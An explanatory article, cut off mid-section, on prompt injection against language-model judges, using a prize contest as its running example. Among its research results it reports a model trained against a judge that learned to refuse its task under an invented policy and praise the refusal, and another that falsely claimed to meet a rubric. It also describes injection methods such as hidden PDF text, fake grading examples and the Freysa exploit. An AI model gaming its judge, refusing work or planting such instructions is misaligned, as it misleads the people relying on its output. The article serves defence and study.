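# Prompt injection in systems that take verdicts from language models: user input, retrieved content and judging criteria

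## How a language model's verdict is produced and where outside text enters

A large language model is a program that takes text and continues it, one short piece at a time. Developers first used such models to write, translate and answer questions, and now also use them to judge. Models mark essays, rank the answers of other models, draft reviews of scientific papers, settle prediction markets and decide whether a blockchain contract releases its money. A model used this way is called a judge model, and researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The verdict is the part of the model's output that the system acts on, such as a score or a yes or no.

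The text that a judge model scores can also change how the model scores it. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that acts as an instruction and changes the output in a way the system's designer did not intend. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. Judge models attract such attempts because much of their input comes from people who want a particular answer.

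### From prompt to payment

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of the field, define a judge model as a function:

$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

$X_n$ is the set of *n* samples under judgment, $C$ is the context (the task instructions, the criteria, any worked examples and any earlier conversation), $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $R$ is the result. With one sample the model gives an absolute score, with two it picks the better one, and with more it produces a ranking. Most prompt injection problems arise because a program joins the samples and the context, which the notation treats as separate arguments, into a single text before the model receives them.

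A small contest, adapted from a sample contract on GenLayer's documentation page *The Equivalence Principle*, shows where outside text enters a model's verdict. GenLayer is a blockchain platform whose contracts can fetch web pages and query language models. In the contest, a sponsor puts up prize money and writes guidelines for a good entry. An entrant types a short description of the work and supplies a link to it. A model scores the entry from 0 to 10, and the contract pays every entry that scores 7 or more. The description field and the payment rule are additions to GenLayer's contract, which takes only guidelines and a link and stores the score.

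One verdict takes four steps:

1. **Assembly.** The contract fetches the page behind the link. It then fills in a template: a request to rate the entry, the sponsor's guidelines, the entrant's description, the text of the page, and the form the answer must take.
2. **Generation.** The model continues this text. If all goes well, the continuation is a short record in JSON, a common data format, with a score and a brief analysis.
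3. **Extraction.** Ordinary code parses the record and takes out the number.
4. **Action.** The contract stores the number and compares it with 7. Money moves or it does not.

In GenLayer's network, one node (the leader) carries out the steps and proposes a result, and other nodes (the validators) vote on whether to accept it.

From the third step onward, the system handles a number with no record of how it was produced. A score of 8 looks the same in the JSON whether the work earned it or a hidden sentence produced it. The analysis field is of little help, since the same model wrote it from the same prompt.

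### One sequence of tokens

Software cuts the whole prompt, including the guidelines and the page, into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional model has one embedding per token, whatever the token's role. The word "approve" therefore has the same embedding whether the sponsor or an entrant wrote it. The model has to infer from the surrounding text whether to follow a passage as an instruction or only process it, which it learned to do in training.

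Developers mark the parts of a prompt with labels such as "Guidelines:" and "Content:", or with special tokens that the model has seen in training as borders between roles. These marks make the model more likely to treat each part as intended, but they are still part of the sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces them. David C says that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'".

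In an SQL injection, an attacker types database code into a web form, and a careless program pastes it into a query, which the database runs. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data separately so that the database cannot run the data as a command. A language model, by contrast, has no separate input for data. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, wished for a call that would take the instructions in one parameter and named blocks of data in others, but in an April 2023 update he called this extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on the current architecture. Zverev and colleagues have since tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the embeddings. This requires access to the model and further training, so most people who build judging systems cannot do it, because they rent a model.

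Prompt injection works because training has made the model good at acting on requests in its input, and that input contains text from strangers. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has authority and is tricked into using it by someone who doesn't. David C's main advice is to limit what the model can do, for example by denying it access to sensitive tools while it processes strangers' emails. This advice gives limited protection in the contest, because the judge model can do damage without any tools. Its score, the one output it is meant to produce, releases the prize.

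Willison coined the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in response to examples Riley Goodside had posted the day before, in which text submitted for translation overrode the request to translate it. Willison pointed out that developers were building products by appending whatever the user typed to their own prompt. In February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that the attacker is the user. They introduced "indirect prompt injection", in which the attacker plants text where a system is likely to retrieve it, without interacting with the system directly. They showed that Bing's chat feature, which ran on GPT-4, acted on web page text that was invisible to the person viewing the page.

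### An inventory of the prompt

Anyone who builds or audits a judging system should begin by listing every piece of text that reaches the model. The list should show who wrote each piece, when it could no longer be changed, who gains from the verdict and who can inspect the text. Outside text arrives through three channels. The direct channel carries text that a participant submits in a field that feeds into the prompt. The indirect channel carries text from web pages, files or other content that the system reads into the prompt. The criteria channel carries the text that defines what counts as good, true or eligible.

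| Text in the prompt | Who wrote it | When it becomes fixed | Who gains from the verdict | Who can inspect it | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to rate, scale, answer format | Developer | At deployment | Nobody, unless the developer has a stake | Anyone who can read the code | None: the designer's own text |
| Guidelines | Sponsor | When the contest opens | Sponsor, who keeps unpaid prizes or may favour an entrant | Every entrant | Criteria |
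| Description | Entrant | On submission | Entrant | Sponsor and developer, in the stored entry | Direct |
| Linked page | Entrant, site owner, or anyone who can post there | At each fetch | Entrant, or a rival who wants a low score | Anyone, but only as the page stands now | Indirect |

The linked page is the hardest input to document. The entrant may not have written it, and if it has a comment section, part of the text may come from other people, including a competitor. The text is fixed only when the program fetches it, and in GenLayer's design each validator usually repeats the task, so the page is fetched several times. GenLayer warns developers that raw web data differs between nodes because of caching, cookies and dynamic content. GenLayer's sample contract stores only the score and the analysis, so an auditor who opens the link a month later sees the page as it is then, and the text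 the model received may no longer exist anywhere. A developer who wants to investigate disputes has to save that text.

The guidelines are less safe than they look, because in the contest a party with money at stake wrote them, while developers tend to treat criteria as part of the system. GenLayer's sample code keeps the guidelines and the link in the same submission record. If the program that creates this record let entrants fill in both fields, they would set the standard for their own work, and the code of the judging step would look the same.

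Real prompts often hold more than four pieces. The context in the survey's definition includes worked examples and earlier conversation, and each of these needs its own row. Such pieces are easy to overlook. For example, in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 conference papers. To anchor its ratings, they gave the model a reference paper for each possible score, chosen because all its human reviewers had agreed on that score. This is a sensible way to calibrate ratings, but it made text by outside authors part of the criteria. In a live system, an author whose paper became an anchor could influence every later verdict.

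### Where the categories blur

When a scientist uploads a PDF containing white text on a white background to a conference system, researchers usually call this indirect injection, even though the scientist is a participant who submits the file directly. Zhu and colleagues count user-submitted documents among the external resources that carry indirect injection, and reason that direct injection hardly applies to authors because authors do not control the instructions a reviewer gives the model. David C classes the hidden line in the CV the same way. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) similarly distinguishes direct attackers, who enter commands into the prompt, from indirect attackers, who hide them in external data such as emails, documents or calendar invites.

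The usual label is worth keeping because the route a text takes determines which defences apply. A typed description reaches the prompt exactly as the entrant typed it, and the developer can cap its length or show a human the same text the model receives. A PDF goes through a parser first, and the parser's output can include text that no human reader of the PDF would see. The author's identity helps in working out motive, and the inventory records it in a separate column.

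*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) divides attacks differently. In a "content-author" attack, someone submits manipulated material for evaluation. In a "system-prompt" attack, someone gains access to the template that holds the judge's instructions and tries to override the criteria. The contest's description and linked page would both fall under the content-author attack. The division supports treating criteria as a separate channel, since it depends on whether an attacker can alter the standard or only the material being judged. However, the paper describes the system-prompt attack as a compromise of the pipeline, and a sponsor who writes slanted guidelines has not compromised it, because the sponsor is supposed to write them.

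In the broadest survey, Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works, selected 45 and sorted them into five groups: attacks on judge models, attacks that use a judge model, defences that rely on one, studies that evaluate judge models, and applications that use a judge model for measurement in some other security task. Only eight of the 45 are attacks on the judge itself. The selection was strict and admitted preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations, so the total number of such attacks is surely higher.

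They divide these eight by timing. Training-time attacks corrupt the judge before deployment, for example by poisoning its training data. Inference-time attacks, which include prompt injection, manipulate the input of a finished model. They class rubric manipulation as a training-time attack, which can mislead a builder. In the work they cite by Ding and colleagues, the attacker edits only the natural-language rubric and has no access to parameters or training data. The skewed verdicts affect training only later, when developers use them to train another model. The contest doesn't train a model. Its guidelines enter the prompt at the moment of the verdict, next to the description and the page, so an auditor should look for tampering there.

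### Persuasion, gaming and honest error

Many undeserved 7s involve no injection. An entrant may persuade the model with a glowing description that overstates the work, which could mislead a human judge too. Another may notice that the guidelines reward sourcing and add thirty footnotes of no value. The model then applies the guidelines correctly, but they fail to capture what the sponsor wanted. Sometimes the model is wrong without any such effort by the entrant. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini gave inflated ratings to papers that human reviewers had rated low, before anyone had tampered with the papers.

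A rough way to tell persuasion from an injected instruction is to check what the passage is about. Persuasion is about the entry, such as its merits, its novelty or the effort behind it, while an injected instruction is about the judging, such as the score to give or the rules to set aside. An entry seldom has a good reason to contain text about the judging, but an essay on prompt injection may quote injected instructions, and a tutorial for teachers may discuss how to award marks.

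Some manipulations also fall outside the test. A survey by Al Masoud and colleagues describes work by Zhao and colleagues in which judge models accepted near-empty answers, no more than a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, as correct in up to 80 to 90 percent of cases. These answers contain no instructions or praise. The survey classes them as surface-level perturbations rather than prompt injection, and they are not injection under the definition used here either. Someone can still use them to cause a false verdict on purpose, so a security test that covers only instructions will miss them.

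The right repair depends on this distinction. A detector that looks for embedded commands will not flag the thirty footnotes, and better guidelines will not stop a command in a web page. The distinction also affects how the sponsor may treat entrants. An entrant who wrote to a published standard broke no rule, and one whose weak entry the model overrated did nothing to cause the error.

### Why the same entry can get different scores

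A judge model may give different scores if it scores the same entry twice. This is called non-determinism, and it has several sources that add up.

The best-known source of chance in a model's verdict is sampling. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which in theory removes all chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 judge models, cites earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0, and as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1.

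Even at temperature 0, a model can answer the same prompt differently, because computers round at each step of a long sum and the order of the additions slightly changes the result. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The server's load can therefore change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The lab sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued one way and 8 another. When the lab used low-level routines that keep the order of the sums fixed, all 1,000 answers matched.

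In the lab's test, that repair increased the time for a set of requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent in SGLang, a program for serving models. The repair also requires control over the server, and a different graphics chip or software version can still change the result.

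Verdicts can also vary because of the system around the model, since nodes may run different models and the page may change between fetches. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured several sources of variation on 29 tasks with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, both well behind the models of late 2026. For each task, each model compared the same two answers 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of runs differed from the model's majority verdict. At temperature 0, the figure fell to 2.8 percent for one model and 7.9 percent for the other. The two models' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 tasks, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 comparisons. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so these rates describe close calls, though verdicts were nearly stable on about half the tasks.

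Whether the contest pays for an entry can depend on a close call. Yagubyan also had the judges give scores out of 10, and found that repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Suppose an entry's scores follow a bell curve with that spread around a mean of 6, rounded to whole numbers. The entry would reach 7 in about one run in five. If a sentence in the linked page raised the mean by half a point, the entry would reach 7 in half of all runs, and if it raised the mean by a full point, in about four in five. The spread in a real system will differ, but a verdict is still best treated as one draw from a distribution, which injected text can shift. An attacker therefore doesn't need text that works every time, especially if the rules allow a second entry.

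For the same reason, a single run is weak evidence in either direction. A 7 for a suspicious entry may be due to chance, and a 6 does not rule out an injection. A consistent score is not conclusive either. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) treats self-consistency and agreement with human ratings as separate measurements, because a judge can repeat a score that people would reject. On a fully deterministic server, an injection that works once will work on every rerun of the same prompt.

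### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually measure the strength of an attack by its success rate, which is the share of manipulated cases in which the verdict changes as the attacker wanted. In the contest, the natural way to do this is to take entries that score below 7 when clean, add the manipulated text, and count how many then score 7 or more. This method counts a rise from 6 to 7 but not a rise from 2 to 6.

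Noise in the verdicts makes successful injections harder to count. The entry with a mean of 6 already passes in one run out of five without manipulation. If it passes in half of its runs after the change, the raw success rate is 50 percent, but the injected text accounts for only 30 percentage points of that. A fair test runs the clean entry as often as the manipulated one and reports both pass rates.

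Published figures on prompt injection measure different things, and none of those discussed here gives the chance that a manipulated entry crosses a payment threshold of 7. Zverev and colleagues count an injection as successful when the model's output violates its instruction, as defined by each test set. A judge could violate its instruction by adding a stray sentence and still give the right score, or follow the required format and give a false one. The attacks that Al Masoud and colleagues tabulate are also measured in different ways. Shi and colleagues report success rates of 89 to 99 percent for an attack that makes a judge pick a particular answer from several. Wei and colleagues find that emoji lower the detection of unsafe text by an average of 12 percent. Ding and colleagues measure lost accuracy against a trusted human reference and report losses of up to 27.9 percent on one kind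 of task. Ranking these attacks by their reported figures would mean comparing quantities with different units.

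## Handling text that participants submit

In the contest, the description is the only text that an entrant types and the judge model receives word for word. Such text can raise a score by giving the model an order or by imitating a part of the prompt that carries more weight than an entry, such as a worked example or an official review. Some text wins approval without doing either. This isn't prompt injection, but it harms the sponsor just as much, and a developer has to handle it at the same point in the program.

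### Orders

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested an unprotected grading prompt by adding to each essay an emphatic instruction to drop the grading rules and award the top mark. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points on a 27-point scale, with gains ranging from 2 to 16 points.

Newer models differ widely in how well they resist prompt injection. For *Important You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. They tried three kinds of attack on five graders: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker knew neither the question nor the rubric, and reused the same text on every answer. An attempt counted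 as a success if it raised the score by any amount, and on average 56.9 percent of attempts succeeded.

Hand-written instructions to ignore the rubric raised every score Llama gave. They worked on Claude less than 10 percent of the time, and on some question sets they lowered the average score Claude gave. Some of the successes with Claude may be random variation between runs.

### Imitating the prompt

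Claude did much worse against an attack that contained no instructions. Li, Filippov and colleagues placed 32 invented grading examples before the student's answer. Each example showed an answer with full marks and a justification. Grading prompts often include genuine examples like these to calibrate the scores. With the false examples, the scores Claude gave rose in 20 to 72 percent of cases, depending on the question set.

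*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read from a chat model's internal activations which role it assigns to a passage, such as the user's message, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. They trained the classifiers on identical text inside different role markers, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. In a real conversation, the classifiers identified text in the style of the model's reasoning as reasoning even when the markers labelled it as the user's. Attacks on safety-trained chat models that imitated this style succeeded 61 percent of the time, but only 10 percent when the same argument was reworded in a neutral style. These models weren't acting as judges, but a judge model has to tell its sources apart in the same way. A description that sounds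 like the sponsor's guidelines may therefore influence the score as guidelines do, however it is labelled.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a case from simulated peer review. Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as a meta-reviewer, whose job was to accept a submission if its average review score reached a threshold. The submission's real scores were too low, but the author's rebuttal ended with invented "corrected" reviews. The model recorded an average of 6.3 and accepted the submission. A stronger model might have noticed, but the design was also at fault, because the system already had the real scores and ordinary code could have averaged them and compared the result with the threshold.

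The best-known case with real money is Freysa, a game that opened in November 2024. People paid to send messages to a model that controlled a prize pool and, The Decoder reported, had instructions never to release it. The prompt and source code were public, according to Willison (2024), who counted 482 messages from 195 participants. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* reports that the first message cost $10, the price rose 0.78 percent with each message after it, and 70 percent of the fees went into the pool. The winning message imitated the start of a new session and misdescribed the function that released the money, so the model called that function to accept a supposed donation. The winner received $47,316.

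Only one of the 482 messages sent to Freysa's model succeeded, but it was enough to lose the entire prize pool. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 500 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 63 percent. A low success rate per attempt therefore protects a system only if the system also limits the number of attempts.

### The model and the template

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RobustJudge, a framework for testing judge models. Its current version covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120B, DeepSeek-R1 and several open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers had a weak model write deliberately poor answers, checked them by hand and added the attack text. Judges then either scored the poor answer alone or chose between it and a good reference answer.

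The strongest attack combined several techniques. On translations, averaged over four judges, it succeeded in 94.55 percent of cases when the judge scored one answer and in 51.06 percent when the judge compared two. The first figure counts every case in which the score rose relative to an automatic measure of the answer's quality, so even an unchanged score counts as a success if the added text made the answer worse by that measure. The second figure counts the comparisons in which the judge did not prefer the reference answer.

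Attacks can succeed often but change scores only slightly. Across seven attacks, the average success rate against GPT-5 was 82.82 percent, but the average shift, corrected for quality in the same way, was only about 1.2 points out of 10. In the contest, a shift of that size would raise many entries from 6 to 7 but hardly any from 3 to 7.

The wording around the submission, called the prompt template, can affect whether an attack succeeds as much as the model does. One attack, which fakes a completed answer, never succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B with one widely used template, but with another template it succeeded in 73.33 percent of comparisons. Against Mistral-7B, the same attack had a success rate of 96.25 percent with the first template. Al Masoud and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the study with 12 models, put the effect of the template at up to 40 percentage points.

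Li, Xu and colleagues then improved a template by changing one component at a time and keeping the changes that lowered the attack's success. The resulting template has the judge write its own answer first and explain its choice before making it. It lowered the average success rate of three attacks to 3.61 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and 17.5 percent on Mistral-7B. They tested it only on translation, with small models, and against attacks that were not adapted to it. No template is safe in general, so a developer should choose the template and model together and retest them when either changes.

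The results also depend on the task. Across three attacks, four judges failed to prefer the reference in an average of 74.0 percent of comparisons for code summaries and 69.6 percent for text summaries, but in only 28 to 31 percent for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. The contest is more like the summary tasks, because the model has no correct answer to check an entry against.

### Approval without an order

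In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that collapsed. The model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only stock opening phrases, which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted as correct. The researchers then tested ten near-empty answers of this kind, including a blank space, punctuation marks and openings in four languages, on five sets of questions. The judge had the correct answer in its prompt and only needed to compare the submitted answer with it.

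| Judge | Near-empty answers accepted, average | Worst combination of answer and question set |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.1% | 2.9% |

To retrain the judge, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences from worked solutions, each labelled as wrong, to 160,000 graded answers. The retrained judge rejected openings it had not seen in training and still agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. A developer who rents a model usually can't retrain it this way.

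Simpler remedies gave mixed results. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five runs lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8 to 50.9 percent, but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge only compared two answers, lowered the larger model's rate from 87.6 percent to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on general reasoning. The contest can't use this remedy because it has no reference answer, but a minimum length enforced in code would stop near-empty descriptions before they reached the model.

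Irrelevant text can also change a score. Li, Xu and colleagues tested PAI-Judge, a commercial evaluation service from Alibaba Cloud whose prompts and defences are hidden. Standard attacks changed its scores little, and an automated search guided by the returned scores gave no stable gain. When the researchers appended repetitive, irrelevant text to the flawed answer from that search, the overall score varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10 as the text grew longer. Scores from a second version, PAI-Judge Plus, varied between about 1 and 8. Longer text did not consistently raise the score. The test used a single answer, so the result does not show how common this weakness is.

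Ordinary explanations may be harder to guard against, because honest entrants write them too. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models decide whether an answer to a question about a picture was right. The models rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers that had no explanation and 29.7 percent of those that had a plain justification. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques were no more effective at misleading the models than the plain justification. Filler that had the form of an explanation but no content did not make the models reject fewer wrong answers.

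The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so they had become more lenient but not clearly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a test that measures only accuracy would miss the change. Two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected slightly more wrong answers when an explanation came with them, though Luna rejected fewer on a second set of questions, as the other judges had. The effect grew when the researchers merged the answer and explanation into one text. This is a reason for the contest to have the model score the work before it receives the description.

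### Attack text that models learn in training

An attacker doesn't have to write any of this by hand. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning, which made answers more likely if a judge scored them highly. The judge was a Qwen3-4B model that reasoned before scoring. It had learned from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which the researchers also used to check the results independently.

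The larger model's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then quickly. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers and found the same strategy in all of them. The trained model refused the task, cited an invented policy that forbade it, marked a false end to its answer and added an assessment that praised the refusal. Nobody had taught it to do this. The researchers added rules against this pattern to the prompt of gpt-oss-120b, but it still failed to detect the pattern.

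The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 percent of the time. Models trained in the same way from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did less well there. Judges that scored without reasoning were also easy to exploit, but the answers that worked on them did not work on gpt-oss-120b.

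*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a simpler form of the problem. A model trained against a judge with a rubric increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when the explanation the task asked for was missing. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for such claims and to quote supporting text for each criterion, the rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The contest could adopt the same rule and require a quotation from the work for each guideline.

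These results make accusations of cheating harder to justify. If a developer trained a writing tool using a judge model's scores, an entrant who polishes a description with that tool could unknowingly submit text that judge models overrate.

### What a designer can restrict

In *Prompt Injection*, GenLayer advises contract developers to keep inputs to a minimum, build prompts in the contract's code as far as possible, and restrict the outputs that the model may return. It recommends keeping the contract's logic simple and secure, since an attacker can exploit errors there just as easily. For critical decisions, it suggests that developers consider having a person review the result before it becomes final. A company blog post, *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe*, also advises developers to avoid direct text input from users whenever possible.

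The contest can follow the last three recommendations without changing the entry form. It can reject any score that isn't a whole number from 0 to 10, although this won't catch an 8 that an entrant got by manipulating the model. It can store the judging guidelines where entrants can't edit them, and hold large prizes until a person has looked at the entry. Restricting inputs is harder because the contest exists to judge what people write.

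**Typed fields** accept only a specific kind of value, such as a date, a number or an item from a list. They give the strongest protection because a date field, for example, can't hold an instruction. However, they can record only the facts the designer anticipated. If those were all the facts that mattered, ordinary code could often decide the case without a judge model.

**Prompts built in code** take little effort to implement. The program writes every sentence that does not come from a participant and supplies facts the system already has, such as the deadline or earlier scores. Changing the wording requires a new version of the program, which is slower than editing a text field. This prevents an entrant from rewriting the request, but the entrant's description still ends up in the same sequence of tokens as the request.

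**Length limits** stop attacks that need a lot of text. A description of at most 100 words is too short for 32 graded examples but long enough for an instruction, and PAI-Judge Plus already gave inflated subscores at about 610 characters, or roughly 100 words. A tight limit also penalises entrants whose work needs explaining. Essays are long, so a useful limit is hardly possible in essay marking.

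**Character normalisation** converts different encodings of the same character to one form, and usually also removes invisible characters. This makes hidden or disguised text easier to find, and lets a human reviewer see what the model receives. It does not stop an injected instruction written in ordinary text. Careless normalisation can damage legitimate submissions. One common standard turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so that 10² becomes 102, and removing all invisible characters breaks some words in Persian and several Indian scripts. The program should therefore keep the original text as well as the normalised version.

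GenLayer also proposes stronger cleaning, which it calls "greyboxing". Each validator would paraphrase the prompt, cut it into tokens in an unusual way (retokenisation) or filter it by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. Li, Xu and colleagues tested retokenisation and a perplexity filter on translations, though not GenLayer's versions. Retokenisation cut the attacks' success rate from about 60 to 17 percent, but preserved only 30 percent of the judge's normal scoring behaviour. The perplexity filter let through only 43 percent of honest answers.

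Paraphrasing might weaken an imitation, given what Ye and colleagues found about style, but an injected instruction can remain in the paraphrase, and the paraphrasing model may follow it. The judge would also score prose that the entrant did not write. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026) similarly warns that a model that deletes suspected injections can also remove genuine text and cause new errors in the judgment.

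Limits on attempts complement all of these defenses. The contest can accept one entry per person and publish no scores until it closes, so that an attacker has no feedback to refine a text with. However, honest entrants then cannot correct a mistake, and on a blockchain one person can easily get around the limit by opening several accounts.

Suppose the contest's form also asks for a category and a payout address. The restrictions would then work out as follows.

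| Field | Possible restriction | Cost | What an entrant can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payout address | Fixed format, kept out of the prompt | None | Nothing that affects the score |
| Category | Choice from the sponsor's list | Some entries fit no category | Choose a favourable category |
| Link | Valid address on an approved site; the code fetches the page but keeps the address out of the prompt, since an address can contain words | Excludes people who publish elsewhere | Put any text on the page |
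| Description | Minimum and maximum length, normalised characters | Less room to explain the work | Write an order, an imitation or a persuasive claim |
| Guidelines | Only the sponsor can write them | None for entrants | Nothing, unless the sponsor cooperates |

Only the description field has to accept free text, and the sponsor could drop it. That would remove the entrant's direct channel to the model, but a photographer, for example, could no longer explain a picture whose page contains no text. An entrant who wants to influence the model could also still put the same sentences on the linked page, which the contract will fetch.

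## Handling retrieved pages and uploaded documents

Unlike the description field, a web page or a PDF lets an entrant include text that the judge model receives but a person looking at the page never notices. The sponsor could open the link, see an ordinary portfolio and have no idea why it scored 9.

### How a file can contain text that nobody sees

A PDF is essentially a list of drawing steps that set the font, size or colour, move to a point on the page, or draw characters there. A viewer renders the PDF by carrying out these steps to produce a picture. A text extractor, the program that usually prepares a PDF for a language model, collects the characters and drops most of the rest. White letters on a white page are invisible in the picture, but the extractor returns them as ordinary text. Web pages can hide text in much the same way, because the HTML file holds the text and style rules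 determine what the browser displays.

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes the common ways to hide text in both formats.

| Method | Why a reader misses the text | What software may still read |
|---|---|---|
| Colour or transparency | It matches the background or is fully transparent | The full text |
| Size | It looks like a thin line, or like nothing | The full text |
| Layers | The file switches the layer off | pdftotext, a common extractor, skips it, but ChatGPT read it |
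| Covering | An image lies on top of it | The full text |
| Position | It lies outside the visible page | Depends on how far outside; ChatGPT read text that pdftotext skipped |
| Clipping | The file shrinks the text's visible area to zero | The full text |
| Fonts | The font draws a blank or a different letter | The stored letters, not the drawn ones |

Files also contain text that viewers don't show on the page, such as a PDF's title and keyword fields or the comments in an HTML file. This text reaches the model only if the program that builds the prompt includes it.

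Extraction can also change the order of the text. A PDF need not store its text in reading order, so an extractor either follows the order in the file or works out an order from the text's coordinates on the page. Passages far apart on the page can therefore end up next to each other. Usually this only scrambles a two-column article, but it also means that a person who has checked every visible sentence may not have read the sentences the model receives.

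Whether a model receives text hidden in a PDF depends on the software that reads the file. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, put white text and tiny text into a PDF and tried several ways of reading it. ChatGPT, the PyMuPDF library and Mistral's document service passed on the hidden text when given the PDF itself. Mistral's service did not pass it on when given an image of the page, because it then relied on optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies letters in a picture. Google's Gemini web service did not pass it on either. However, when Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a word from their hidden text appeared in a PDF, the model correctly answered yes. Services change how they read files without announcing it, so developers need to test the reader they use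 and test it again after updates.

*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) points out that most defences inspect the text only after extraction, which removes the colours, coordinates and layers that would show somebody hid something. A filter can still find an instruction in the extracted text, but it can't distinguish a hidden command from a visible quotation. Such a filter would probably flag Murray's own paper, which quotes many of these commands in plain view.

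### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Peer review is the best documented case of hidden text in real use. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to language models in manuscripts on arXiv, a public server for papers not yet reviewed. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the server for phrases typical of such instructions and found 18 papers containing them. Ten contained instructions only to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline of an entire review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the instructions had identical wording, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

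The practice may have started with people who wanted to expose the weakness. The blog post *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, from Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, traces the idea to a November 2024 social media post by Jonathan Lorraine and a December 2024 paper by Rui Ye and others.

Lin treats the count of 18 papers as a lower bound because the search covered only public papers and known phrases, and an author can hide text in the version for reviewers and remove it before publication. After making its decisions in 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) looked for hidden prompts and found a handful among the accepted papers. Murray later ran a detection tool on all 3,257 accepted papers that were still available and found none. The authors may have removed the prompts from their final versions, or the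 tool may have missed them. Either way, checking published papers can't establish what reviewers received.

### What the experiments found

Three teams tested whether hidden instructions change a model's review. All used papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews and many of the papers it rejects.

Keuper had ten models review 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2024 and counted a paper as accepted if the model rated it "borderline accept" or better. In this part of the study, Keuper added a short request for high or low scores directly before the paper's text, after that text had been extracted. The results therefore measure the effect of an instruction that has reached the model, but not how often instructions reach it.

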